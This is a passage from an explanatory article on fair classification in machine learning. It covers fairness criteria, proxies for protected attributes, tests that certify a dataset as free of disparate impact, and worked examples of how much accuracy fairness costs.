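# Whether strongly predictable protected attributes make fair classification infeasible

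## The claim, the terms and a worked example

Fair classification is the part of machine learning concerned with how automated decisions about people affect different groups, such as women and men or older and younger applicants. Most of the research dates from the 2010s onward, but Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, trace its ideas to the arguments over standardized tests and hiring that followed the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. One worry in the field is that sex or race may be so predictable from the rest of the data that no classifier trained on it can be both fair and useful.

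A classifier is a rule that takes recorded facts about a person and returns one of two decisions, such as granting or refusing a loan. These facts are called features, written X, and might include income, years of schooling and length of employment. The true outcome is Y, with Y = 1 for the positive case (the person repays) and Y = 0 for the negative one. The decision is Ŷ, and a good classifier makes Ŷ match Y as often as possible. A learning program builds the rule from past cases where both X and Y are known, and the lender then applies it to new people whose Y is not yet known.

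The protected attribute, A, is a characteristic on which decisions should not discriminate. Caton and Haas give gender, ethnicity and age as common examples. They add that the law names many such attributes, but few researchers have asked which others deserve protection. Two groups, advantaged (A = 1) and disadvantaged (A = 0), are enough for the argument here.

### Where the claim comes from

The claim goes back to a passing remark by Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues (2022) in *Navigating Ensemble Configurations for Algorithmic Fairness*. They had tested a large set of bias mitigators (methods that change the data, the training or the decisions to make a classifier fairer) on thirteen datasets. They wrote that the protected attributes in two of these were "strongly predictive", and so "it is difficult to fit either well in a fair manner". One of the two, TAE, holds 151 evaluations of university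 teaching assistants, and its protected attribute is whether the assistant speaks English natively. The other is the passenger list of the *Titanic*, with survival as the outcome and sex as the protected attribute. *Searching for Fairer Machine Learning Ensembles*, the version they published in 2023, repeats the remark unchanged.

"Difficult" is much weaker than "infeasible", and the remark concerns only two datasets. It is easily generalized to the claim that fair classification fails where the protected attribute is strongly predictive. That claim is ambiguous, though it sounds like common sense, because "predictive" doesn't specify what predicts what.

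### Two quantities behind one word

Feffer and colleagues meant the *predictive power* of the protected attribute, which is how much A contributes to predicting the outcome Y. They judged this by feature importance, a score for how much a trained model relies on a feature. Native English ranked first among the features in TAE, and sex ranked second in the *Titanic* data.

In two other datasets, one on incomes in the 1994 US census (Adult) and one on a fire department's promotion exam (Ricci), the predictions depended mostly on features other than the protected attributes, yet few good results seemed to come from these datasets either. Feffer and colleagues conjectured that the strong features were highly correlated with the protected attributes. In the census data, the strongest feature was being married, which could well carry information about sex. The conjecture concerns the *predictability*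 of the protected attribute, meaning how well A can be predicted from the other features X. A feature or combination of features that carries information about A is a proxy. Caton and Haas give ZIP code as an example of a proxy for race, and occupation as one for gender.

A protected attribute can be highly predictable and still have no power to predict the outcome. Suppose a rail company wants to predict which of its passengers will arrive late, and its booking records contain first names. First names reveal sex in nearly every case, so sex is almost perfectly predictable. But if men and women ride the same trains, sex has no predictive power for who arrives late. A forecast based on the trains is also fair without any adjustment, because it will flag men and women at the same rate.

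Now suppose a blood bank wants to guess which donors are taller than 170 centimeters and knows only their month of birth and blood group. Neither helps predict a donor's sex, A, so predictability is nil. But in most of Europe, most men are above that height and most women are below it, so adding sex to the records improves the guesses and predictive power is high.

An attribute may predict the outcome well on its own but add little once the other features are known, because they already contain much of the same information. If the blood bank also recorded shoe size, knowing a donor's sex would improve the guesses by much less, though sex and height would be as closely related as before. "A predicts Y" can therefore mean either that A predicts Y on its own or that A improves predictions already based on X.

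### Criteria of fairness

Whether a decision rule counts as fair depends on the criterion. The usual ones compare rates between groups, and P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) stands for the share of the disadvantaged group that receives a positive decision. The quantity to hold them against is the base rate, the share of a group whose true outcome is positive:

P(Y = 1 | A = a), for a = 0 or 1

The base rate describes the people, whatever the classifier does. *Demographic parity* describes only the decisions. It holds when both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate:

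P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

This formula does not include the true outcome Y. Caton and Haas consider that a disadvantage because the criterion ignores real differences between the groups. Defenders of the criterion may answer that the recorded differences often result from past unfairness.

Exact equality is rare in practice, so researchers often use the *disparate impact ratio*, which measures how far a rule is from it:

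P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

A value of 1 is parity, and 0.8 is the customary threshold. The threshold comes from hiring guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). This is a rule of thumb, so a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers, which is a concern with a dataset of 151 rows.

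The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 9, 2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional, but noted that they were still in effect. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines, and the National Law Review reported that the official agenda projected final action for November 2026. In machine learning, the 0.8 threshold has become a convention that does not depend on the guidelines. Feffer and colleagues, for example, accepted average ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 when selecting mitigators. The upper limit is 1 divided by 0.8, which applies the same threshold to disparities in the other direction.

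Two further criteria bring the true outcome back in. *Equal opportunity* requires that people whose true outcome is positive receive positive decisions at the same rate in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

For a lender this means that creditworthy women and creditworthy men have the same chance of a loan. The rule may still treat people who would default differently by group. *Equalized odds* closes that gap by adding a second condition, equal false-positive rates:

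P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1)

Both conditions compare people with the same Y, so a difference in base rates does not by itself violate them. A classifier that made no errors would approve everyone with Y = 1 and no one with Y = 0 in either group, so it would meet equalized odds whatever the base rates. It would fail demographic parity badly if the base rates differed widely. A claim that fair classification is infeasible on some dataset therefore means little unless the criterion is specified.

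### Accuracy and F1

The other part of the trade-off is how well the classifier predicts. *Accuracy* is the share of decisions that match the true outcome, P(Ŷ = Y). It is a suitable measure when positive and negative outcomes are about equally common, but it is misleading when one of them is rare.

If 50 of 1,000 people have a positive outcome, a classifier that predicts a negative outcome for everyone is right 950 times. Its accuracy is 95%, but it finds none of the 50 positives. A second classifier finds 40 of the 50 and raises 60 false alarms. It is right about 40 positives and 890 negatives, so its accuracy is 93%, lower than that of the useless classifier.

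*F1* is a score built to avoid this. It combines precision, the share of positive decisions that are correct, with recall, the share of true positives that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. The second classifier has a precision of 40/100 = 0.4 and a recall of 40/50 = 0.8, so its F1 is 0.64/1.2, or about 0.53. The first has a recall of zero and, by convention, an F1 of zero, so the second now ranks higher, as it should.

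F1 does not count correctly rejected negatives, so of the two lazy answers, it guards only against "no to everyone". If 950 of the 1,000 outcomes were positive, a classifier that said yes to everyone would have a precision of 0.95, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.97. A high F1 is therefore impressive only if it beats the score of "yes to everyone" on the same data. Feffer and colleagues built that comparison into their automated search. The code in the 2022 version sets the bottom of the F1 scale at the score for "yes to everyone".

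### What "infeasible" could mean

Taken literally, the claim is false for every dataset. A bank that lends to everyone satisfies demographic parity because both groups receive loans at a rate of 1, and a bank that lends to no one satisfies it at a rate of 0. Both banks also satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds, because they make the same decision for every applicant. A fair classifier therefore exists however strongly A is tied to X or to Y, and building one requires no data.

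The claim must then be about how useful a classifier can be once it is fair, and it has two serious readings. One concerns the price of fairness, which is the difference in accuracy between the best classifier overall and the best one that meets the fairness criterion. This loss is a matter of degree, so calling fairness infeasible in this sense means that the loss is more than somebody is willing to accept. A hospital and an advertiser may well disagree about whether losing two percentage points is acceptable.

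On the other reading, feasibility is a yes-or-no question, and fair classification is infeasible on a dataset if no rule that satisfies the criterion beats the better of the two constant decisions, "yes to everyone" and "no to everyone". The better constant's accuracy equals the share of the more common outcome, which is 95% among the 1,000 people above. If the measure is F1 instead, the constant to beat is "yes to everyone".

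These readings can lead to opposite conclusions. Requiring fairness may lower accuracy by ten points and still leave a classifier far better than a constant one. But if the unrestricted classifier is only half a point better than a constant one, a loss of half a point removes its whole advantage.

Experiments, by contrast, test whether particular programs, in a particular search, found a rule that was both fair and accurate. The remark about TAE and the *Titanic* is based on this kind of evidence. Feffer and colleagues kept only results that ranked in the top third on both fairness and F1, and few results from those two datasets passed. A search can produce few passing results because no good rule exists, or because the mitigators were poor, the data limited or the filter strict. The result therefore does not establish that a useful fair classifier is impossible on either dataset.

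### A thousand applicants

A small invented case makes it possible to work these things out exactly. An employer has 1,000 applicants, 500 in each of two groups. In the advantaged group (A = 1), 60% are truly qualified, which is 300 people. In the disadvantaged group (A = 0), 30% are, which is 150 people. The outcome Y is whether an applicant is qualified, and the decision Ŷ is whether the employer accepts the applicant. The base rates are

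P(Y = 1 | A = 1) = 0.6 and P(Y = 1 | A = 0) = 0.3

The example assumes that "qualified" is a fact which the records capture without error. Real data seldom meet that assumption. Survival on the *Titanic* does, but the outcome in TAE is an evaluation of someone's teaching. If the evaluators marked assistants down for their accents, Y already reflects that prejudice.

A perfectly accurate classifier would accept exactly the 300 qualified applicants in one group and the 150 in the other. The acceptance rates would equal the base rates, so the disparate impact ratio would be 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, well below 0.8. A gap this large is plausible, since the corresponding ratios in the data that Feffer and colleagues used, before any mitigation, are 0.449 for TAE and 0.263 for the *Titanic*.

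## How other features reveal the protected attribute

The employer who accepts exactly the qualified applicants doesn't need to know anyone's group, but the list of accepted applicants still gives information about group membership. Although the groups are equally large, 300 of the 450 accepted applicants are advantaged, so guessing "advantaged" for anyone on the list is right two times in three. Qualification is a weak proxy for group membership here, and real records usually contain stronger ones.

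### Single proxies and combinations

Postcodes are the standard example of a feature that reveals race. In a city where black and white families live in different districts, a bank that turns down whole districts can reject most black applicants without recording anyone's race. Lenders and insurers did this for decades in some US cities (Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues, 2021, *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*). The practice is known as redlining.

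A feature can reveal race without the decisions depending on race. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a bank that serves two white zip codes and two black ones. If the bank refuses everyone from the black zip codes, it is using zip code as a stand-in for race. If it instead lends only in the two suburban zip codes, one white and one black, an applicant's zip code still reveals their race, but the bank's decisions are unrelated to race.

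A bank can also hide its use of a proxy. In another of their examples, it accepts only the applicants from white zip codes who are keen on a loan and only the applicants from black zip codes who are not. If half of each group is keen, both groups have an acceptance rate of one half, so demographic parity holds even though the bank rejects every keen applicant from a black zip code.

The best-known proxy for sex is the value "husband" of the "relationship" feature in the Adult census data. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, found that being a husband and having a spouse in the armed forces were the two features most correlated with sex. In COMPAS, a set of US criminal records used to predict reoffending, age and the number of prior offenses were most correlated with race. In the German credit data, which cover 1,000 loan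 applicants, age and the number of dependents were most correlated with sex, though neither reveals a person's sex as "husband" does.

Even "husband" reveals a person's sex only when it applies. A husband in the 1994 census is a man, but someone who is not a husband may be a woman or an unmarried man. Other features, such as occupation and working hours, can help distinguish the two.

Many weak features together can predict a protected attribute as well as one strong feature. Suppose that each of many yes-or-no features is true of 60% of one group and 40% of the other. A guess based on one feature is wrong 40% of the time. If the features are independent of each other within each group, a majority vote among three of them is wrong 35% of the time, among 25 about 15%, and among 101 only about 2%. The error falls because the misleading features are less likely to form a majority as more features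 are added. Real features overlap, so the error falls more slowly, and a feature that duplicates another adds nothing.

Features that are useless individually can together reveal the group completely. Khodadadian and colleagues describe two features that behave almost like independent coin flips, with an outcome that depends on whether they differ. If the group A takes the place of the outcome and the coins are fair, neither feature is correlated with A, but the pair determines it. Checking the columns of a dataset one at a time would miss this proxy.

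Datta and colleagues conclude that any protected class is likely to be predictable from a large enough set of input features. They add that banning all inputs that allow such prediction would rule out most machine-learned models. The claim that predictability makes fair classification infeasible is therefore harder to accept, because the problem would affect nearly every dataset with many columns, not only a few unusual ones like TAE or the *Titanic*.

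### What remains when A is deleted

The obvious remedy is to delete the column that records A. But the proxies stay in the data, and training can shift weight onto them. Grabowicz and colleagues show how with a simple model of loan interest rates. Let x₁ be an applicant's salary, x₂ the wealth of the neighborhood and a the applicant's race, coded as a positive number for white applicants and a negative one for others. All three are measured as deviations from the average. A prejudiced clerk sets the rate at

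y = b − x₁ − a

where b is a base rate. The clerk pays no attention to the neighborhood. A program trained on all three features recovers this formula exactly and gives x₂ no weight.

Now delete race and train again. Suppose that salary has no correlation with race or neighborhood, that x₂ and a have the same spread, and that the correlation between them is r. The best linear fit becomes

ŷ = b − x₁ − r·x₂

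The neighborhood now affects the rate, although it never affected the clerk's decisions. It gets this weight because it is the best available substitute for race.

The average neighborhood score differs between the groups by r times the difference in a, and the fitted formula multiplies that by r again, so the remaining racial gap is r² times the original one. Deletion leaves 64% of the gap when the correlation is 0.8 and 9% when it is 0.3. It also makes white applicants from poor neighborhoods pay more than they did under the prejudiced clerk.

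Grabowicz and colleagues use the term *induced discrimination* when the way a model handles the protected attribute, A, changes the influence of features associated with A. They tested for it in 2022 with simulated data in which two features and A all affected the outcome. As they raised the correlation between one feature and A from 0 to 1, a model trained without A relied increasingly on that feature, although the feature's true effect stayed the same.

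In a second simulation, the outcome depended on a single feature that was moderately correlated with A, and A itself had no effect. Ordinary training was harmless here, but some bias mitigators made decisions about people depend on another feature that had no bearing on the outcome. Methods that train under a fairness constraint began to use this irrelevant feature as it became a better proxy for A, because it offset the informative feature and let the model keep using that feature while still satisfying the constraint.

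Their own remedy is to keep A during training and average it out afterwards. For each applicant, the program calculates the prediction for every value of A and weights these predictions by the size of the groups:

ŷ(x) = P(A = 0)·ŷ(x, 0) + P(A = 1)·ŷ(x, 1)

In the loan example, averaging gives b − x₁, which removes race and neighborhood from the formula and eliminates the gap. In the simulation where A affected the outcome, averaging left a smaller gap in positive decisions than deletion did. On Adult, COMPAS and German credit, most of the mitigators in the comparison achieved even smaller gaps, but they were less accurate and either used A or changed the influence of the features most correlated with it. Averaging preserves any difference between groups that comes through legitimate features, so it does not aim at demographic parity.

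In 2017, Datta and colleagues removed sex from the Adult data and trained a decision tree, a series of questions about a person that ends in a prediction. The first question was about relationship status, which distinguishes husbands from wives and so indicates sex. They remark that the ideal solution would be to remove the indication of sex from that feature. Merging "husband" and "wife" into "spouse" would do this while still recording that a person is married. Being married might still carry some information about sex, as Feffer and colleagues suspected, but much less than the original feature did.

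In the Japanese credit data, which hold 125 loan applications, the other features contained little information about sex that training could use. This was true even though one of the expert's rules supplied with the data denies credit to unemployed, unmarried women. Datta and colleagues deleted sex from the data, trained a decision tree, and measured association with sex on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. The tree's decisions scored only 0.005, and its first split, on unemployment, scored 0.020.

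Not every proxy is objectionable. Grabowicz and colleagues cite graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where women were admitted less often than men overall because they applied to departments with lower admission rates. The choice of department carries information about sex, but the overall process was judged legal. Whether a feature may influence a decision is a legal and ethical question that cannot be settled by measuring the feature's correlation with A.

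### Measuring predictability

To measure how predictable A is, an auditor trains a classifier to predict A from the other features, without using the outcome Y. The auditor then counts errors on people left out of the training data, because the classifier could have memorized the records it was trained on. In a small dataset where no two people have the same record, memorizing would make any attribute look perfectly predictable.

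The usual summary is the balanced error rate. If  is the guess at a person's group, it is

[P(Â = 0 | A = 1) + P(Â = 1 | A = 0)] / 2

The balanced error rate is the average of the two groups' error rates, so each group counts for half, whatever its size. Plain accuracy is misleading when one group is much larger. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 people belong to the advantaged group. A program that guesses "advantaged" for everyone is 90% accurate, even though it ignores the features. Its error rate is 0 in the large group and 1 in the small one, so its balanced error rate is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

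A second program identifies 80% of each group correctly. It is right about 720 advantaged and 80 disadvantaged people, so its accuracy is 80%, lower than that of the useless program. Its balanced error rate is 0.2, because the features reveal a great deal about the group. Anyone who compared only accuracies would wrongly conclude that the features reveal nothing.

*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026) shows the same effect in a simulation of 10,000 people with three yes-or-no features. The features had identical distributions in both groups, so they could not help predict which group a person belonged to. Accuracy still rose steadily as the groups became more unequal in size, because the program defaulted to guessing the larger one.

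Lin and Booth report results on real data using another measure that does not depend on group size, the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They compared three methods that look for clusters in the features to recover the protected attribute without being shown it. The AUC was between 0.70 and 0.77 for sex in Adult, and between 0.57 and 0.62 for race in COMPAS. An auditor who can train on the true groups should normally do better, so these figures probably understate how predictable A is.

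Mutual information is an alternative that requires no classifier:

I(X; A) = Σ P(x, a) · log [P(x, a) / (P(x)·P(a))]

The sum runs over all combinations of feature values and groups. It is zero if X and A are independent and grows as X removes more of the uncertainty about A. Khodadadian and colleagues point out that it captures nonlinear relationships and works for attributes with any number of values. But P(x, a) is hard to estimate when there are many features and few people.

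Some measures of association between a feature and a protected attribute differ slightly from predictability. Datta and colleagues use a normalized measure that is high only if the feature predicts the group and the group also predicts the feature. Suppose there are four zip codes of equal size, two entirely white and two entirely black. Zip code predicts race perfectly, so the balanced error rate is 0. But race doesn't predict which of two zip codes a person lives in, so the normalized score is only 0.5. This measure suits their purpose of finding the exact step in a program that amounts to race, but it understates how well zip code predicts race.

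Khodadadian and colleagues also argue that mutual information with A is not by itself a measure of discrimination. For example, the rail company's passenger names reveal sex but are unrelated to who arrives late. Their score is the product of three quantities: the information that the features carry about A, the information that they carry about A among people with the same outcome, and the information about the outcome that they share with A. The score is therefore zero if any of the three is zero.

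The middle quantity is zero when the features reveal nothing about A among people with the same outcome. Every rule based on those features then satisfies equalized odds. This is the employer's situation if the only feature is qualification itself, but accepting the qualified still gives a disparate impact ratio of 0.5.

### From predictability to disparate impact

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required intelligence test scores and high school diplomas. The company did not explicitly decide by race, but its requirements had a disparate impact on black workers. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, start from this case and ask whether an auditor who cannot see the employer's program, which may be secret, could guarantee from the data alone that no program based on X will have a disparate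 impact.

Any rule with a large disparity between groups is itself a predictor of the group. If a company hires mostly men, then "man" is a reasonable guess for anyone it hired. So if nothing in the data predicts the group, no rule based on the data can treat the groups very differently.

The theorem makes this exact. Say that a dataset *admits* disparate impact if some rule based on X has a disparate impact ratio of 0.8 or less. Let β be the rule's selection rate in the disadvantaged group, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0). Feldman and colleagues proved that a dataset admits disparate impact exactly when A is predictable from X with a balanced error rate of at most

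1/2 − β/8

The proof needs only arithmetic. Write γ for the selection rate in the advantaged group, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), and suppose that a rule has a ratio β/γ of at most 0.8. Then γ is at least 1.25β. Now turn the decisions into guesses, "advantaged" for everyone the rule selects and "disadvantaged" for everyone it rejects. The guess is wrong for the selected members of the disadvantaged group, a share of β, and for the rejected members of the advantaged group, a share of 1 − γ. The balanced error rate is therefore

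(β + 1 − γ)/2 = 1/2 − (γ − β)/2

Since γ is at least 1.25β, the difference γ − β is at least β/4, and the balanced error rate is at most 1/2 − β/8.

The other direction runs the same steps backwards. Suppose that a program guesses people's groups with a balanced error rate of at most 1/2 − β/8, where β is now the share of the disadvantaged group that it mistakes for advantaged. Use its guesses as decisions and select everyone it takes to be advantaged. The selection rates are again β and γ, and the bound on the error means that γ − β is at least β/4. So γ is at least 1.25β, and the ratio is at most 0.8. ∎

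For the employer who accepts exactly the qualified applicants, β is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5 − 0.3/8 = 0.4625. Predicting that qualified people are in the advantaged group and unqualified people are in the disadvantaged group misclassifies the 150 qualified people in the disadvantaged group (30%) and the 200 unqualified people in the advantaged group (40%). The balanced error rate is the average of these two rates, 0.35, which is below the threshold, as it must be when the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.5.

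The threshold is close to guessing, so a dataset passes only if it contains almost no information about A. A predictor that mistakes 30% of the disadvantaged group for advantaged and 62% of the advantaged group for disadvantaged has a balanced error rate of 0.46, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Used as a decision rule, it still produces disparate impact, because it selects 30% of the disadvantaged group and 38% of the advantaged group, a ratio of 0.79.

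### Possible and actual disparity

The theorem shows that no rule based on X can have a disparate impact if A is unpredictable. If A is predictable, the theorem shows only that some rule based on X would have one, and that rule may be one nobody would want to use. The proof constructs that rule by selecting people who seem advantaged, whether or not they are qualified.

Suppose the 1,000 application forms also contain first names, which reveal each applicant's group without error. The balanced error rate drops from 0.35 to 0. A prejudiced employer could now accept the entire advantaged group and nobody else, which would give a ratio of 0. But the perfectly accurate rule still accepts the same 450 qualified applicants, and its ratio is still 0.5.

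If 45% of each group is qualified instead, the names still predict A perfectly and the prejudiced rule is still available. The most accurate rule, however, now accepts 225 people from each group, for a ratio of 1, and satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. In this example, the disparity of the most accurate rule depends on how A is related to Y, not on the names.

Feffer and colleagues suspected that the features that best predict the *outcome* in the Adult and Ricci data are also correlated with the protected attribute. This conjecture is more careful than the general claim because it concerns how the features relate to both the outcome and the protected attribute. Measuring only how well the features predict the protected attribute cannot establish it.

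### The certification test

Feldman and colleagues turned the theorem into a test. The auditor trains a classifier to predict A from X with the lowest possible balanced error rate, estimates β from the data and calculates 1/2 − β/8. If the classifier's error is above this threshold, the auditor certifies the dataset as free from disparate impact, whatever program the employer runs on it.

The certificate is only as reliable as the auditor's classifier, because the theorem concerns the best possible predictor of A, and a poor one may miss a pattern that the employer's program will find. Feldman and colleagues are optimistic that as learning programs become better at finding subtle proxies, auditors can use the same programs to detect them.

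Their experiments used three datasets. The Ricci data cover 118 firefighters who took a promotion exam, with race as the protected attribute. The German credit data cover 1,000 applicants, whom they split by age at 25, where earlier work had found the most discrimination. The Adult data cover 48,842 people, with sex as the protected attribute. They tested each dataset in its original form and in 20 altered versions, with the features' information about the protected attribute partly or fully removed. For each version, they compared the balanced error rate in predicting the protected attribute with the disparate impact ratio of three common types of classifier trained to predict the outcome.

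The test worked well. Almost no version with an error above the threshold had a ratio below 0.8. The few exceptions were very close to the threshold, and Feldman and colleagues attribute them to errors in estimating β. All three original datasets had ratios below 0.8.

Some classifiers had ratios above 0.8 even though A was predictable enough for the dataset to fail the test. Feldman and colleagues do not count these cases as failures of the method, because for every such dataset at least one other classifier had a ratio close to 0.8 or below it. But the cases still show that ordinary classifiers trained to predict the outcome can avoid disparate impact when A is predictable.

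The 2014 results from Feldman and colleagues probably understate how predictable sex is in the full Adult data. Their method for altering the data requires features with a natural order, so they first removed all the others, including relationship status, which can take the value "husband." In 2026, Lin and Booth kept relationship and marital status and used them, together with age, to recover sex.

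### Low selection rates and a corrected test

The test becomes weak when β, the selection rate of the disadvantaged group, is small, because the threshold then approaches 0.5, the error rate of a coin flip. Feldman and colleagues noticed that a company could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from that group without hiring them, which would lower β and make the company's discrimination harder to detect.

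Suppose an employer selects 2% of the disadvantaged group and 4% of the advantaged group. The ratio of selection rates is 0.5, as in the original example, but the balanced error rate is (0.02 + 0.96)/2 = 0.49, only 0.0075 below the threshold of 0.4975. With 500 people in each group, chance typically shifts the measured error by about 0.005, so an auditor could easily get a measurement on the wrong side of the threshold.

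A deeper problem, which more data would not solve, is the choice of β. In the proof, β is the selection rate of the particular rule in question, but an auditor who wants a guarantee for every possible rule has to take it from somewhere else, such as past decisions. For example, if the only feature is golf club membership, and 8% of the advantaged group and 2% of the disadvantaged group are members, the best guess at a person's group has a balanced error rate of (0.02 + 0.92)/2 = 0.47. If past decisions selected 30% of the disadvantaged group, the threshold is 0.4625, and the dataset passes because its error rate is higher. Yet an employer who hires only club members would select the disadvantaged group at 0.02/0.08 = 0.25 times the rate of the advantaged group.

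Feldman and colleagues recommend using the lowest plausible value of β when its true value is uncertain. This choice is safe, but if very selective rules are plausible, the threshold is practically 0.5 and hardly any dataset can pass.

*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) analyzes how the balanced error rate relates to the ratio between two groups' selection rates, the lower divided by the higher. If a program guesses people's groups with a balanced error rate of 0.4 or less, using its guesses as decisions always gives a ratio of 0.8 or less. There is no fixed limit in the other direction, because a rule that selects very few people can have a severe disparity and a balanced error rate arbitrarily close to 0.5.

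Their correction is to weight the two kinds of error differently. For a chosen ratio τ, set c = 1/(1 + τ) and calculate the cost-sensitive error

(1 − c)·(1 − γ) + c·β

where 1 − γ is again the share of the advantaged group that the rule rejects, and β the share of the disadvantaged group that it selects. With τ = 0.8, c is 5/9, so mistaking a disadvantaged person for an advantaged one costs slightly more than the opposite mistake. Menon and Williamson proved that the ratio is at least τ exactly when this error is at least 1 − c, which is 4/9, or about 0.444. For τ = 0.8 the proof takes two lines:

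(4/9)(1 − γ) + (5/9)β ≥ 4/9

5β ≥ 4γ, which means β/γ ≥ 0.8

The threshold no longer depends on the selection rate, so the auditor no longer needs to guess it. The golf club has an error of (4/9)(0.92) + (5/9)(0.02) = 0.42, and the corrected test rightly does not certify it. The table compares the two tests on rules that all have a ratio of 0.5.

| Selection rates (disadvantaged, advantaged) | Balanced error rate | Its threshold, 1/2 − β/8 | Cost-sensitive error | Its threshold |
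|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 100% | 0.250 | 0.4375 | 0.278 | 0.444 |
| 30%, 60% | 0.350 | 0.4625 | 0.344 | 0.444 |
| 10%, 20% | 0.450 | 0.4875 | 0.411 | 0.444 |
| 2%, 4% | 0.490 | 0.4975 | 0.438 | 0.444 |

In the last row, the cost-sensitive error is also very close to its threshold. The correction works without knowledge of β, but a disparity among a handful of selected people is still difficult to measure.

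Menon and Williamson checked their result on the German credit data, again with age as the protected attribute. They trained models to predict the age group, corrupting some of the training labels to get models of varying quality. The cost-sensitive error was above its threshold exactly when the ratio was above 0.8. This is expected, because the two conditions are algebraically equivalent for any rule on any data. The equivalence also holds if the auditor looks only at people whose true outcome is positive, but the test is then for equal opportunity instead of demographic parity.

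A dataset fails the corrected test if some combination of feature values is more than 1.25 times as common in the advantaged group as in the disadvantaged group, because a rule that selects only people with that combination has a ratio below 0.8. If there is no such combination, no rule can have a ratio below 0.8, because a rule's selection rate in each group is the sum of the frequencies of the combinations it accepts. A dataset with dozens of features will almost always have such a combination. Whether an accurate rule would favor the people who have it depends on how often their true outcome, Y, is positive, and neither test uses Y. Menon and Williamson account for Y separately, with a "fairness frontier" that gives the smallest loss of performance for each level of fairness.

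## What determines the accuracy lost to fairness

The employer's most accurate rule produces a disparity because the base rates differ, at 60% in the advantaged group and 30% in the disadvantaged one. These base rates also largely determine how much accuracy the employer must give up to make the rule fair.

### When every outcome is known

Suppose the employer knows who is qualified and which group each applicant belongs to. Without a fairness requirement, it makes no mistakes. Demographic parity forces it to accept the same share s of both groups. If s lies between 30% and 60%, the employer has to turn away some qualified advantaged applicants, or accept some unqualified disadvantaged ones, or both. The number of wrong decisions is

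500 × (0.6 − s) + 500 × (s − 0.3) = 150

The rate s cancels out, so every rate in this range produces the same number of mistakes. At 60%, the employer accepts 150 unqualified people from the disadvantaged group. At 30%, it rejects 150 qualified people from the advantaged group, and at 45% it makes 75 mistakes of each kind. Rates outside the range lead to more mistakes. Fairness therefore lowers accuracy from 100% to 85% within this range, but demographic parity does not determine who bears the loss.

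Requiring a disparate impact ratio of 0.8 sacrifices less accuracy. The employer can keep accepting all 300 qualified advantaged applicants and raise the other group's acceptance rate to 0.8 × 60% = 48%, or 240 people. Only 150 of them are qualified, so 90 decisions are wrong and accuracy falls by 9 percentage points. Lowering the advantaged group's rate instead would require rejecting 113 qualified people. Equal opportunity sacrifices no accuracy, because the perfectly accurate rule already accepts every qualified person in both groups.

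The parity calculation works for any two groups. If p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the population, and b₀ and b₁ their base rates, the share of wrong decisions is

p₀·|s − b₀| + p₁·|s − b₁|

Moving s toward the larger group's base rate prevents more mistakes in that group than it causes in the smaller one. The best s is therefore the larger group's base rate, and all the mistakes fall on the smaller group:

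price of demographic parity = (share of the smaller group) × (difference in base rates)

For the employer, the accuracy loss is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. The loss can be small simply because the disadvantaged group is small. If only 10% of the applicants were disadvantaged, it would be 3 percentage points, although 30% of the decisions about disadvantaged applicants would still be wrong.

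### A lower bound for every classifier

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a related result that holds for imperfect classifiers too. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference in base rates:

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |b₁ − b₀|

A rule that accepts a share s of a group with base rate b must get at least a share |b − s| of that group's decisions wrong, because s and b can differ only through errors. Parity requires the same s in both groups, and its distances from the two base rates, b₀ and b₁, add up to at least |b₀ − b₁|. At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least |b₀ − b₁|/2, which is 15% for the employer.

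The bound gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. Zhao and Gordon point out that the overall error can be small even if the error for a minority is large. Multiplying their bound by the smaller group's share gives a lower bound on the overall error. This is the same product as before, so any classifier that satisfies parity in the employer's example makes at least 150 mistakes, whatever its features and training.

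If the classifier only approximately satisfies parity, the difference in acceptance rates lowers the bound by the same amount. When the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.8, the employer accepts 60% and 48% of the two groups, so the bound is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18. The employer's error rates are 0 and 90/500 = 0.18, which meet the bound exactly.

The bound applies to a fair classifier's total errors, but the accuracy lost to fairness is the increase in errors. A classifier that already makes many mistakes may become fair without making many more. Zhao and Gordon tested this in 2019 on the Adult census data, in which 32.7% of the people were women, and 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earned at least $50,000. Under parity, a classifier that predicted every income correctly would lose 6.4 percentage points of accuracy, which is the share of women multiplied by the gap between the two rates (0.327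 × 0.197).

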